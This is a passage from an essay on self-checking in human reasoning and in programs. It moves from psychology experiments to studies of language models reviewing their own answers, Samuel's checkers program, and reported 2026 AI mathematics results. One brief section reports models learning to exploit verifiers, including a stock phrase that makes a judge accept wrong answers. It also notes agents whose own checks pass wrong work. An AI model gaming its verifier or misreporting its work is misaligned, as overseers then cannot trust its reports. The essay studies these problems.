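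Discover magazine pointed out that the main results leave out everyone who noticed the trick, and that those people tended to be better at the logic problems. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who got the switched problem right said they noticed, against 41% of those who got it wrong. Those who didn't notice may just not have been paying much attention. But only 32% of the people who said they noticed could identify the altered problem, so some of them may have been fooled too. The main results therefore describe a particular half of the sample and probably make people in general look worse than they are.

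Trouche and colleagues suggest that this laziness may even be useful, because it saves effort to start a conversation with a rough argument and let the other person find its flaws. If they are right, human reasoning works best when somebody else checks it. That would count against the VoegelinView essay, which treats the need for an "external test" as a defect of algorithms that human insight makes up for.

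### An error in a proof about Lean

Mathematicians check their work more carefully than people paid 70 cents to do logic problems online, but they also miss errors. For example, the faulty proof about Lean's rules left Carneiro with two conjectures in place of theorems. The first, "unique typing", is roughly that any two types the rules assign to the same expression are equal. The second would let him conclude that when two types are equal, their corresponding parts are also equal.

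He found the false step while turning his theory of the rules into a form that Lean could check. He had sorted typing arguments into numbered levels, and the proof required that substituting one expression into another give a result at the higher of their two levels. Substituting an expression from level 3 into one from level 2 would then give a result at level 3. But the levels can add up, so the result is only guaranteed to be at level 5 or below. He still thinks both statements are true, but he needs a different way to organise the proof.

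Carneiro clearly caught his own mistake, and a defender of the human mind can fairly cite the case. People overlook this kind of mistake when they reread a proof, because the false step is small and the conclusion is plausible. Carneiro found it during a project that required him to spell out every step for a program. We can't tell from one case how often mathematicians catch such errors, or how many stay in print because nobody has tried to formalise the proof.

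### The water jars

The supposed contrast involves both checking an answer and giving up a method when a better one is available. The psychologist Abraham Luchins studied the second in 1942. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one of his problems, in which people have to measure out exactly 100 units of water using three empty jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units.

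The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, pour off 21 units into the first jar, and then fill the 3-unit jar from it twice. That leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins followed this with several problems that have the same solution: fill the middle jar, then take away the first jar once and the third jar twice. After that came problems of two new kinds. These examples are from DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*:

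| Jars | Target | Learned method | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42 (fails) | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Most people went on using the long method for problems like the first one. Many then said that a problem like the second was impossible. People who got that problem without the earlier practice solved it quickly. Luchins called the effect "Einstellung", a German word for a mental set.

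Only the failure on the second kind of problem is clearly a mistake. The long method gives the right answer to the first kind, and nobody had asked for a shorter one. When Luchins later showed people the short method, some complained, "You did not teach us that method." Warning people beforehand with the words "Don't be blind" led more of them to find it. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose, although Luchins had reported that extra practice made no difference.

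*Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* (Pope-Caldwell and Washburn, 2022) describes a newer version of the experiment that needs no arithmetic. In it, 67 American students learned to click on two squares in the right order and then on a triangle. In half of the later trials, the triangle was visible from the start and the students could go straight to it. Only seven did so more than half the time.

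Eye tracking suggested that the others had seen the triangle, because they looked at its position more often when it was there. The experimenters then showed 34 of the students a video of somebody taking the shortcut. Afterwards 24 of them used it in most trials, but ten still did not. Pope-Caldwell and Washburn conclude that the students had seen the shortcut but not tried it. Some may have thought it was against the rules, since they had learned the task from a machine that buzzed at every wrong click.

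Several species of monkeys and apes have also done this task, and the habit affects them much less than it affects American students. Other primates can therefore drop a learned routine too, and on this task some seem more ready to do so than people.

### Chess experts and the familiar mate

Luchins's subjects had practised for only a few minutes, whereas chess masters have practised for years and have ratings that measure their skill precisely. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong players a position in which White could force checkmate in five moves by a famous sequence, the smothered mate, or in three moves by a less familiar one. The players had to find the shortest win and could take as long as they liked.

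In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that every chess player they tested noticed a smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. All six grandmasters found the shorter mate, which took three moves, along with half of the international masters and 18% of the masters. None of the candidate masters found it. When the experimenters moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, everyone who had missed the three-move mate found it.

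Other experts did not expect these results. Twelve of them looked at both solutions and guessed that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one. One said that no master would miss it.

To find out what was going wrong, the researchers tracked the eyes of two new groups of candidate masters. The first group saw the original position and the second saw the version with the bishop moved. Again, nobody in the first group found the short mate and everybody in the second group did. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that players in the first group said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

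The players were wrong both about the position and about what they were doing. This is a bigger problem for the idea of a self-checking mind than a missed checkmate alone, because a person who sincerely reports having searched for alternatives may hardly have looked at any.

Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance to that of players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never win a game against them. This figure is uncertain because it comes from comparing experts on the original position with weaker players on the altered one, and the groups were small. For instance, two of 11 masters succeeded, compared with one of eight players three standard deviations below them. Candidate masters matched average players because nobody in either group succeeded, so the result doesn't show whether one group was much closer to succeeding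 than the other.

The players who failed typically spent only eight or nine seconds looking for a shorter mate before they announced the smothered one. If they had been offered a prize for finding the shorter mate, they might have looked for several minutes and done better.

A follow-up study by Sheridan and Reingold (2013), *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at the corner of the board where that move was. The nine experts who found the best move also looked at the familiar one early on, but gradually turned away from it.

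In three other problems the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts played it, and most of the weaker players avoided it too. So people can drop a familiar idea when they see that it fails. They have much more trouble when it works well enough, because nothing prompts them to keep looking. The earlier chess experiment and the triangle task fit this pattern, but Luchins's last problem does not, since his subjects knew their method had failed and still found no other.

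### Learning new games and new words

Researchers designed these experiments to produce rigidity, so the results provide little evidence of how flexible people are in general. Other experiments measure how fast people learn something unfamiliar.

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple, unfamiliar video game without instructions. Players had to climb ladders, avoid enemies and fetch a key to open a door. They typically finished in about two minutes. The researchers then redrew the game so that the ladders, keys and enemies were unrecognizable, but kept the rules the same. Players then took more than 20 minutes.

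The players in the first version learned quickly because they already knew what keys and ladders are for. The same sort of prior knowledge draws a chess master to the smothered mate. Still, people finished the version where most of that knowledge was useless, and nobody had to explain the game to them.

People can also learn a great deal from very few examples. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to pick out another drawing of it from a set of 20 characters. The participants were wrong only 4.5% of the time.

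In 2023, Lake and Marco Baroni gave people a harder task, using a tiny invented language. If "lug" means a blue circle, "lug fep" means three blue circles and "wif" means a green circle, then "wif fep" should mean three green circles. Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, then interpreted new and often longer phrases correctly about 81% of the time. Many of their errors followed sensible habits from ordinary language, such as assuming each word stands for exactly one thing.

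Both experiments also tested programs. In the first, a program built to learn characters from single examples made slightly fewer errors than people. In the second, a neural network trained on many similar invented languages did about as well as people did. The programs had training for only one kind of task, while the people had no special preparation. The people's ability was therefore broader, but these results don't support the idea that programs can't learn from a few examples.

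### From behaviour to mechanism

*Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, offers one explanation for how the same people can be so flexible and so rigid. It proposes that people avoid the mental effort of keeping all the details of a task in mind and of switching from one way of seeing the task to another. A person with a simple picture of a problem can plan quickly and well with it, but may keep using it after it no longer fits the problem.

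An explanation like this treats the mind as weighing effort, and a programmer could write a program that does the same. A much cruder program would reproduce part of the water-jar result if it first tried the last method that worked and searched through the other combinations only if that method failed. On the jars of 23, 49 and 3 units it would use the long method, as most of Luchins's subjects did. On the jars of 28, 76 and 3 units it would get 42, reject that answer and soon find 28 − 3.

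It doesn't follow that people run such a program. The psychologist John Anderson pointed out in 1978 that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so an experiment that records only what people do can't show which one produced it. Eye tracking narrows the choice a little by ruling out the explanation that the chess players searched the whole board evenly and had bad luck. But a program could also direct a camera at the wrong squares, so eye tracking can't show whether the players were running one.

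Even perfect results would not have shown that people can do something no program can, because that would take evidence about an infinite class of problems, which no experiment can collect. If every candidate master had found the short mate and every writer had caught every slip, they would have solved a finite number of problems, and a program with a table of the answers could do the same.

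## Experiments on language models checking their own answers

Psychologists can disguise a person's own argument as a stranger's only so often before the person gets suspicious. A language model is a program trained to continue a text piece by piece, and researchers can play the same trick on one thousands of times. They have done so to find out whether models can check their own answers. Some of their results seem to contradict each other, partly because they have tested three different things:

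- **Unaided review.** The model gets its own answer back with a request to look for mistakes, and no other information.
- **Outside feedback.** A test, a calculator or a person supplies information about whether the answer is right.
- **Trained verification.** Developers first train the model to judge answers, using examples that experts or another checker have marked. It then reviews its own answers without help.

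### How much a reviewer helps

Suppose 60 out of 100 answers are right, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so about 82% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts 90% of the wrong ones, it accepts 54 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so 60% of the accepted answers are right, the same share as before the review.

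Error rates vary a lot between reviewing models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language model, judging solutions to a standard set of maths problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. If 60 out of 100 answers were right, about 79% of the answers it accepted would be right. A specialised model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. About 98% of the answers it accepted would be right, but it would reject about 24 of the 60 right answers. Its figures may overstate its accuracy, because researchers made the wrong answers by introducing errors into solutions.

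Repeating the review can help a great deal if each judgement is independent. If the reviewer accepts 30% of wrong answers each time, only about one wrong answer in 400 will then pass five reviews. But if it accepts the same 12 wrong answers every time, further reviews won't catch them. The benefit of review therefore depends on whether the reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the author, which seems especially likely when they are the same model.

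### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review themselves

In 2023 many researchers believed that language models could improve their answers just by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with access to the review. The questions included school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

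| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2, maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 answered 200 questions in each test, so its fall from 82% to 80% amounts to four questions. But GPT-3.5 lost nearly half its right answers on the common-sense test. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards another option. On the maths problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer. When it did change one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one.

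Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that the experimenters in those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on common-sense questions. This is outside feedback, and it is very strong in a multiple-choice test because each time the model is told it is wrong, it can rule out an option.

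Another apparent success came from having several copies of a model criticise each other. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, got 83.0% of the maths problems right. This was better than a single answer, but a majority vote among nine separate answers, with no criticism, got 88.2%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose tasks for which a short program can check any answer exactly. In the Game of 24, the goal is to make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. In graph colouring, the goal is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, the goal is to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 tried 100 problems of each kind, with up to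 15 rounds of review.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews itself | Exact checker replies "wrong" | Exact checker, 25 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

For the last column, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same question again until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. GPT-4 got no information about its earlier attempts, yet it did better than with feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognise a right one. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because GPT-4 solved 87% of those problems when the checker also told it the first error in each failed plan. Blocksworld was also the only task on which GPT-4 did better by reviewing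 its own answers.

In a separate test, GPT-4 reviewed 500 colourings and rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time. Because the other 382 colourings were wrong, a program that always printed "wrong" would have scored 76.4%. For this reason, *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how well models check factual claims, counts a reviewer as useful only if it does better than always giving the more common verdict.

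GPT-4 was a much better reviewer in the Game of 24, where it accepted 79% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. But only 5% of its first answers were right, so most of the answers it accepted would still be wrong. Out of every 100 answers, it would accept about four right ones and ten wrong ones.

### The same error under another name

A model that leaves an error in its answer may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these possibilities, Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In one version of a simple test, the user asked what 1 + 1 is and added that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asked the question, and Tsui began the model's reply with "The answer is 3".

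Models often corrected an error in the user's message but left the same error uncorrected in their own reply. Tsui measured this gap as the share of successful corrections lost when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. With a gap of that size, a model that corrected 80% of users' errors would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own replies.

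Tsui blames the training data, because people usually correct their writing before they publish it, so the polished examples used to train models rarely show a writer taking something back. In the ordinary training collections Tsui examined, the typical example contained no expressions such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the typical example contained 30 such expressions in one collection and 170 in the other.

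Two experiments support this explanation. Tsui trained one model further on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its gap shrank by 76%. Hardly any of these examples were about maths, but the model improved on maths problems. In the other experiment, Tsui added only the word "Wait" after the error, which shrank the average gap by 89.3%. Qwen3-14B's rate of correct answers rose from 12% to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached in its own reasoning mode. The reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no gap.

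These percentages come from texts that all contained an error, so they don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one, as GPT-3.5 did. Most of the errors were also planted. When Tsui presented models' real errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So a model misses some errors only because they are in its own text, but it may lack the knowledge to catch most of the others.

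In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how easy each error was to miss. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own.

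Those numbers make a big difference in the example with 60 right answers out of 100. If the reviewer accepts 30% of another model's wrong answers, 82% of the answers it accepts are right. If its odds of accepting its own wrong answers are 2.32 times as high, it accepts about 50% of them, and 73% of the accepted answers are right. At 8.53 times, it accepts about 79% of them, and only 63% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 60% without review.

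A model's own errors are probably hard for it to reject because they are the wrong answers it finds most plausible. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes a test in which a model reviewed wrong answers it had not written. It changed 75% of the hard ones, 93% of the easy ones and 99% of the irrelevant ones. A model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on which wrong answers the experimenters choose. *The Future of Facts* gives the example that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France.

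Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but only to a limited extent. *Checking the Checkers* found that nine leading models judging the same answers were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Proof checkers that copy each other's design have the same weakness.

### Reviewing Olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school pupils six problems that need full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model review its own proofs of the 2025 problems, with no access to the web, code or other tools:

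1. The model writes a proof and tries to improve it.
2. Under new instructions, the same model goes through the proof step by step as a strict examiner. It lists errors and gaps but does not try to repair them.
3. The model can go over the list again and remove false alarms.
4. The model revises the proof using the list, and the examination starts again.

The procedure accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and stops if serious faults keep appearing. It solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When an independent group had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best, the models scored between 21% and 38%.

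This is unaided review, and it worked on problems far harder than those on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made their answers worse by reviewing them. The models were better and the instructions were more careful. The procedure also used a lot of computing time, so the comparison with 32 attempts doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reviews and how much from the extra computing. When other researchers reran the procedure for *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), they allowed up to 30 rounds of examination and repair per run and up to 100 runs per problem, and it still returned no solution to two of their hardest problems.

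Huang and Yang had the impression that their examiner seldom missed a serious error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed, but they did not measure how often it was wrong. If their impression was right, the examiner's mistakes were fairly independent from one run to the next, which repeated review requires.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that the newer Gemini 3 Pro could find the right final answers to the 2025 Olympiad problems, but that its first proofs often had errors and gaps. Reviewing and rewriting the proofs clearly improved them, though Problem 6 remained very hard.

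### Training a model to mark its own proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into the same problem when it built a model for writing proofs. When the model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the model to assess its proofs better.

The researchers first had mathematicians mark proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and rewarded a verifier for giving marks close to theirs. But the verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right mark while citing a fault that wasn't there. So they trained another model to check whether the faults in the verifier's reports were real, and made this check part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the reports, as judged by that model, rose from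 0.85 to 0.96.

The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. The proof's mark counted for 0.76 of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment for 0.24. If the proof deserves 0, the model scores 0.24 for correctly explaining why and nothing for calling the proof perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores the full 1. The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw, and a still higher one for fixing it before finishing.

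For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 reviews, or for at most 16 rounds. Mathematicians who marked the results found it had solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. On problems it had not fully solved, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

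This model received its outside information during training, from the mathematicians' marks. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human markers with repeated automatic reviews, which agreed well with the experts in spot checks. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) mentions another method, SCoRe, which uses trial and reward to teach a model to correct itself over several turns.

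Training a model against a verifier is risky if the model can learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could make Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average. The figure was 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1, an early reasoning model. A self-proving model avoids this risk when its verifier is an exact program, but nobody has such a program for proofs written in ordinary English.

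### Agents that test their own work

An agent that works by typing commands into a computer can get outside feedback at any time, for example by running a program it has written. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten such agents on a standard set of tasks. The agents tried to check their finished work 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed the agents' checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they found.

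Running a program gives reliable information about what it does, but the agent decides what to test. An agent that has misread the task may test for the wrong thing, much as the designers of the missile-warning system at Thule did not account for the moon. More checks of the same kind would not correct that mistake.

Better models may also leave errors that are harder to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do, because the stronger models' errors are deeper. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right, far more than GPT-3.5 did, and on review accepts 99% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. About 96% of the answers it accepts will be right, so the review improves accuracy by only about one percentage point.

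### Failure rates and theorems

Turing's and Gödel's theorems do not explain these failures. Stechly and colleagues' exact checker for colourings is a single short loop that checks each connection in turn. GPT-4 rejected correct colourings that this loop accepts, so the failures cannot come from a limit on all programs. The theorems also do not apply to a finite test such as these 500 colourings.

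Prompting and training can also change the failure rates. Adding the single word "Wait" to the input made Qwen3-14B about seven times as likely to recover from an error, and DeepSeek trained a model to stop approving its own bad proofs. By contrast, no prompt or training can produce a program that solves the halting problem. The claim that language models can't check their work is therefore about particular models, tasks and instructions, and may be out of date a year later.

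Better rates don't weaken the theorems either. Even if a model marked every competition proof correctly, Turing's construction would still produce a program for which the model could not correctly answer "halts" or "runs forever". But version (f), that no program can check a given piece of its own output, is false for language models too, because they can do this with some rate of error, as people do.

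### Judging research proposals

Mathematicians largely agree about whether a proof is complete, but many other tasks have no exact check and experts disagree about them, so it is hard to measure how good a reviewer is. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such task, choosing between proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the one the researcher preferred.

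The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. All the other models, including Opus 4.6, which was judging its own proposals, scored within the range that guessing could produce.

Baig and colleagues found some reasons for the low scores. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. With more time to reason, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest.

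The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research is worth doing. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, and the 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because one of them found the choice clear. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points either way because the test has only 92 pairs.

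Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, since Fable 5 already agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

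## Observed cases of programs doing what their designers could not

In theory, even a short program can outdo its designer at any problem whose answers a computer can check. The first famous program to outdo its designer in practice was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. By 1959 it played better than he did.

### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of board features, such as how many more pieces one side had and how many moves were open to it. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time. For most of them, he did not supply a weight or say whether it should be positive or negative.

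The program found the weights by comparing its own scores. Suppose it scores a position at +3, then looks three moves ahead and gets −1 if both sides play the moves it rates best. The second score is usually more reliable, because by then any threatened capture has happened. The program therefore treats +3 as too high, so it lowers the weights of the features that favoured its side and raises the weights of those that counted against it. In practice games, a copy that kept adjusting its weights played a copy with fixed weights. When the adjusting copy won, the fixed copy took over its weights.

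Samuel reported that his checkers program was better at the game than he was after eight to ten hours of play. *Arthur Samuel*, an obituary by McCarthy and Feigenbaum (1990), describes how the program later also learned from a book of expert games, adjusting its weights to choose the experts' moves as often as possible. In 1961 the editors of *Computers and Thought* asked Samuel for the best game the program had played. He used the request as an excuse to challenge the Connecticut champion, ranked fourth in the country, and the program won.

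The program was still far from the best. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against the two players contesting the world title, and other programs outclassed it in the 1970s. But it had outdone its designer at the task he wrote it for. In the ordinary sense of "outdo", this refutes version (c), that a program cannot outdo or surprise its designer.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The mathematician Norbert Wiener cited the checkers program in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He said that machines that learned checkers clearly beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and that people who had played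 them found their tactics original.

He acknowledged that the programs had limits. They could consider only a fixed list of features, and they finished off opponents clumsily because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one. Chess-playing machines had only reached the level of a fair amateur.

Wiener worried mostly about time. He allowed that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but this could take them years, and the machine would have finished long before. He imagined a machine running a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsold bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

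Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

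Samuel was defending (a), that everything a program does follows from its code and its input, together with a claim about whose intentions the program carries out. He could not have been defending (c), since he had published the evidence against it a year earlier. Wiener was denying (c), and nothing in his article conflicts with (a). Both men could be right about the checkers program. Samuel supplied the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, and the program beat him using weights that the rule produced from the games. Simon's reply to Lovelace, published the same year, made the same distinction.

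They did disagree about control. Samuel's point about intentions is little comfort to the owner of the bottle factory, because the machine is carrying out exactly the intention he gave it. A subsidiary intention can also be one the programmer never thought of and would have rejected.

Samuel ended by saying that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's". The second belief is roughly mechanism, which some of his opponents would have happily accepted, and a checkers program can't be used to determine whether mechanism is true.

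### The Lovelace test

One way to decide such disputes is to fix a standard in advance. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed one in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A program passes the Lovelace test if:

1. It produces some output, such as a story.
2. It does this by a process it can repeat, and not through a chance hardware fault.
3. Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

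Bringsjord and Ferrucci wrote BRUTUS, a program that produces short stories about betrayal. It fails the Lovelace Test because they can explain how it arrives at each story.

Samuel's program would probably also fail the Lovelace test, because he could have traced every change in its weights from a record of its games. Yet it played better than he did, so a program can fail the test and still outdo its designer.

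The test also depends heavily on what counts as an explanation. If tracing every step is enough, then by (a) a designer with enough time can explain anything a program does, and no program can pass. If the explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, a neural network could pass with a worthless story, because nobody can briefly explain how its billions of parameters produced it. The test measures how well designers understand their programs, but whether a program has outdone its designer depends on the quality of its output.

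### Go

The best-known example after checkers came from Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. In the second game it made a move that it estimated a human player would choose about one time in 10,000. Commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but later considered it one of the best of the match.

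AlphaZero followed in 2017. Its designers gave it the rules, the goal of winning and a method of learning, but no human games. It played against itself, and within hours or days it was beating the strongest existing programs at chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. The same learning program worked for all three games.

A program can more easily surpass its designers at a game, because it can play millions of times and the rules determine who has won. It cannot practise this way on an open problem in mathematics, and nobody at the company that built it knows the answer. In the autumn of 2026, language models at Anthropic and OpenAI solved several famous open problems.

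### An operator with no invariant subspace

A linear operator turns vectors into vectors in a way that respects addition and scaling. For example, rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis leaves every vector on the axis fixed and turns every horizontal vector into another horizontal one. The axis and the horizontal plane are invariant subspaces, meaning the operator never moves a vector out of them. The Conversation's *Has a mathematician solved the 'invariant subspace problem'?* (2023) explains that the problem becomes difficult when the number of dimensions is infinite.

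The space, written ℓ², consists of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. The operator must be bounded, meaning there is a limit to how many times longer it can make a vector. The problem is whether every such operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. A closed subspace includes every vector its members come arbitrarily close to.

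Many operators on ℓ² obviously have an invariant subspace. For example, the shift turns (a, b, c, …) into (0, a, b, …). It turns any list that begins with 0 into another list that begins with 0, so these lists form an invariant subspace.

A counterexample has to be much less orderly. Take any nonzero vector x and apply the operator T repeatedly to get Tx, T(Tx) and so on. All sums of multiples of these vectors, together with everything those sums come arbitrarily close to, form a closed invariant subspace. In a counterexample, this subspace has to be all of ℓ² for every nonzero x.

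The Swedish mathematician Per Enflo found such an operator on a different kind of infinite-dimensional space in the 1970s. In 2023, he posted a paper arguing that ℓ² has no such operator.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the method. Claude builds larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and gives them nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. For example, the shift on three coordinates turns (a, b, c) into (0, a, b), then (0, 0, a), then (0, 0, 0). The construction links these spaces and adds small disturbances, chosen so that the operators approach a limit on ℓ². Every operator on a finite-dimensional complex space of dimension two or more has a nontrivial invariant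 subspace, so the property Claude needed appears only in the limit. The result also means that Enflo's 2023 argument contains a mistake.

According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), an internal Anthropic model found an argument addressing the problem. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. People had already posed the problem, developed the theory of operators and found counterexamples on other spaces.

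### The exponent 9/4

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication ended a long search for lower exponents and makes Freivalds' test provably faster than multiplying for large matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, so its exponent is 3. Volker Strassen lowered this to about 2.81 in 1969. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the 2024 record as 2.371055.

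The proof that the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication is 9/4 has two parts. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method whose exponent can be brought arbitrarily close to 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers, and a separate proof extended this to every field (a number system with the four usual operations). Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, describes the second part, a 24 November paper proving that no method has a lower exponent. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson said that the value 9/4 surprised him less than the prospect of proving any lower limit above 2.

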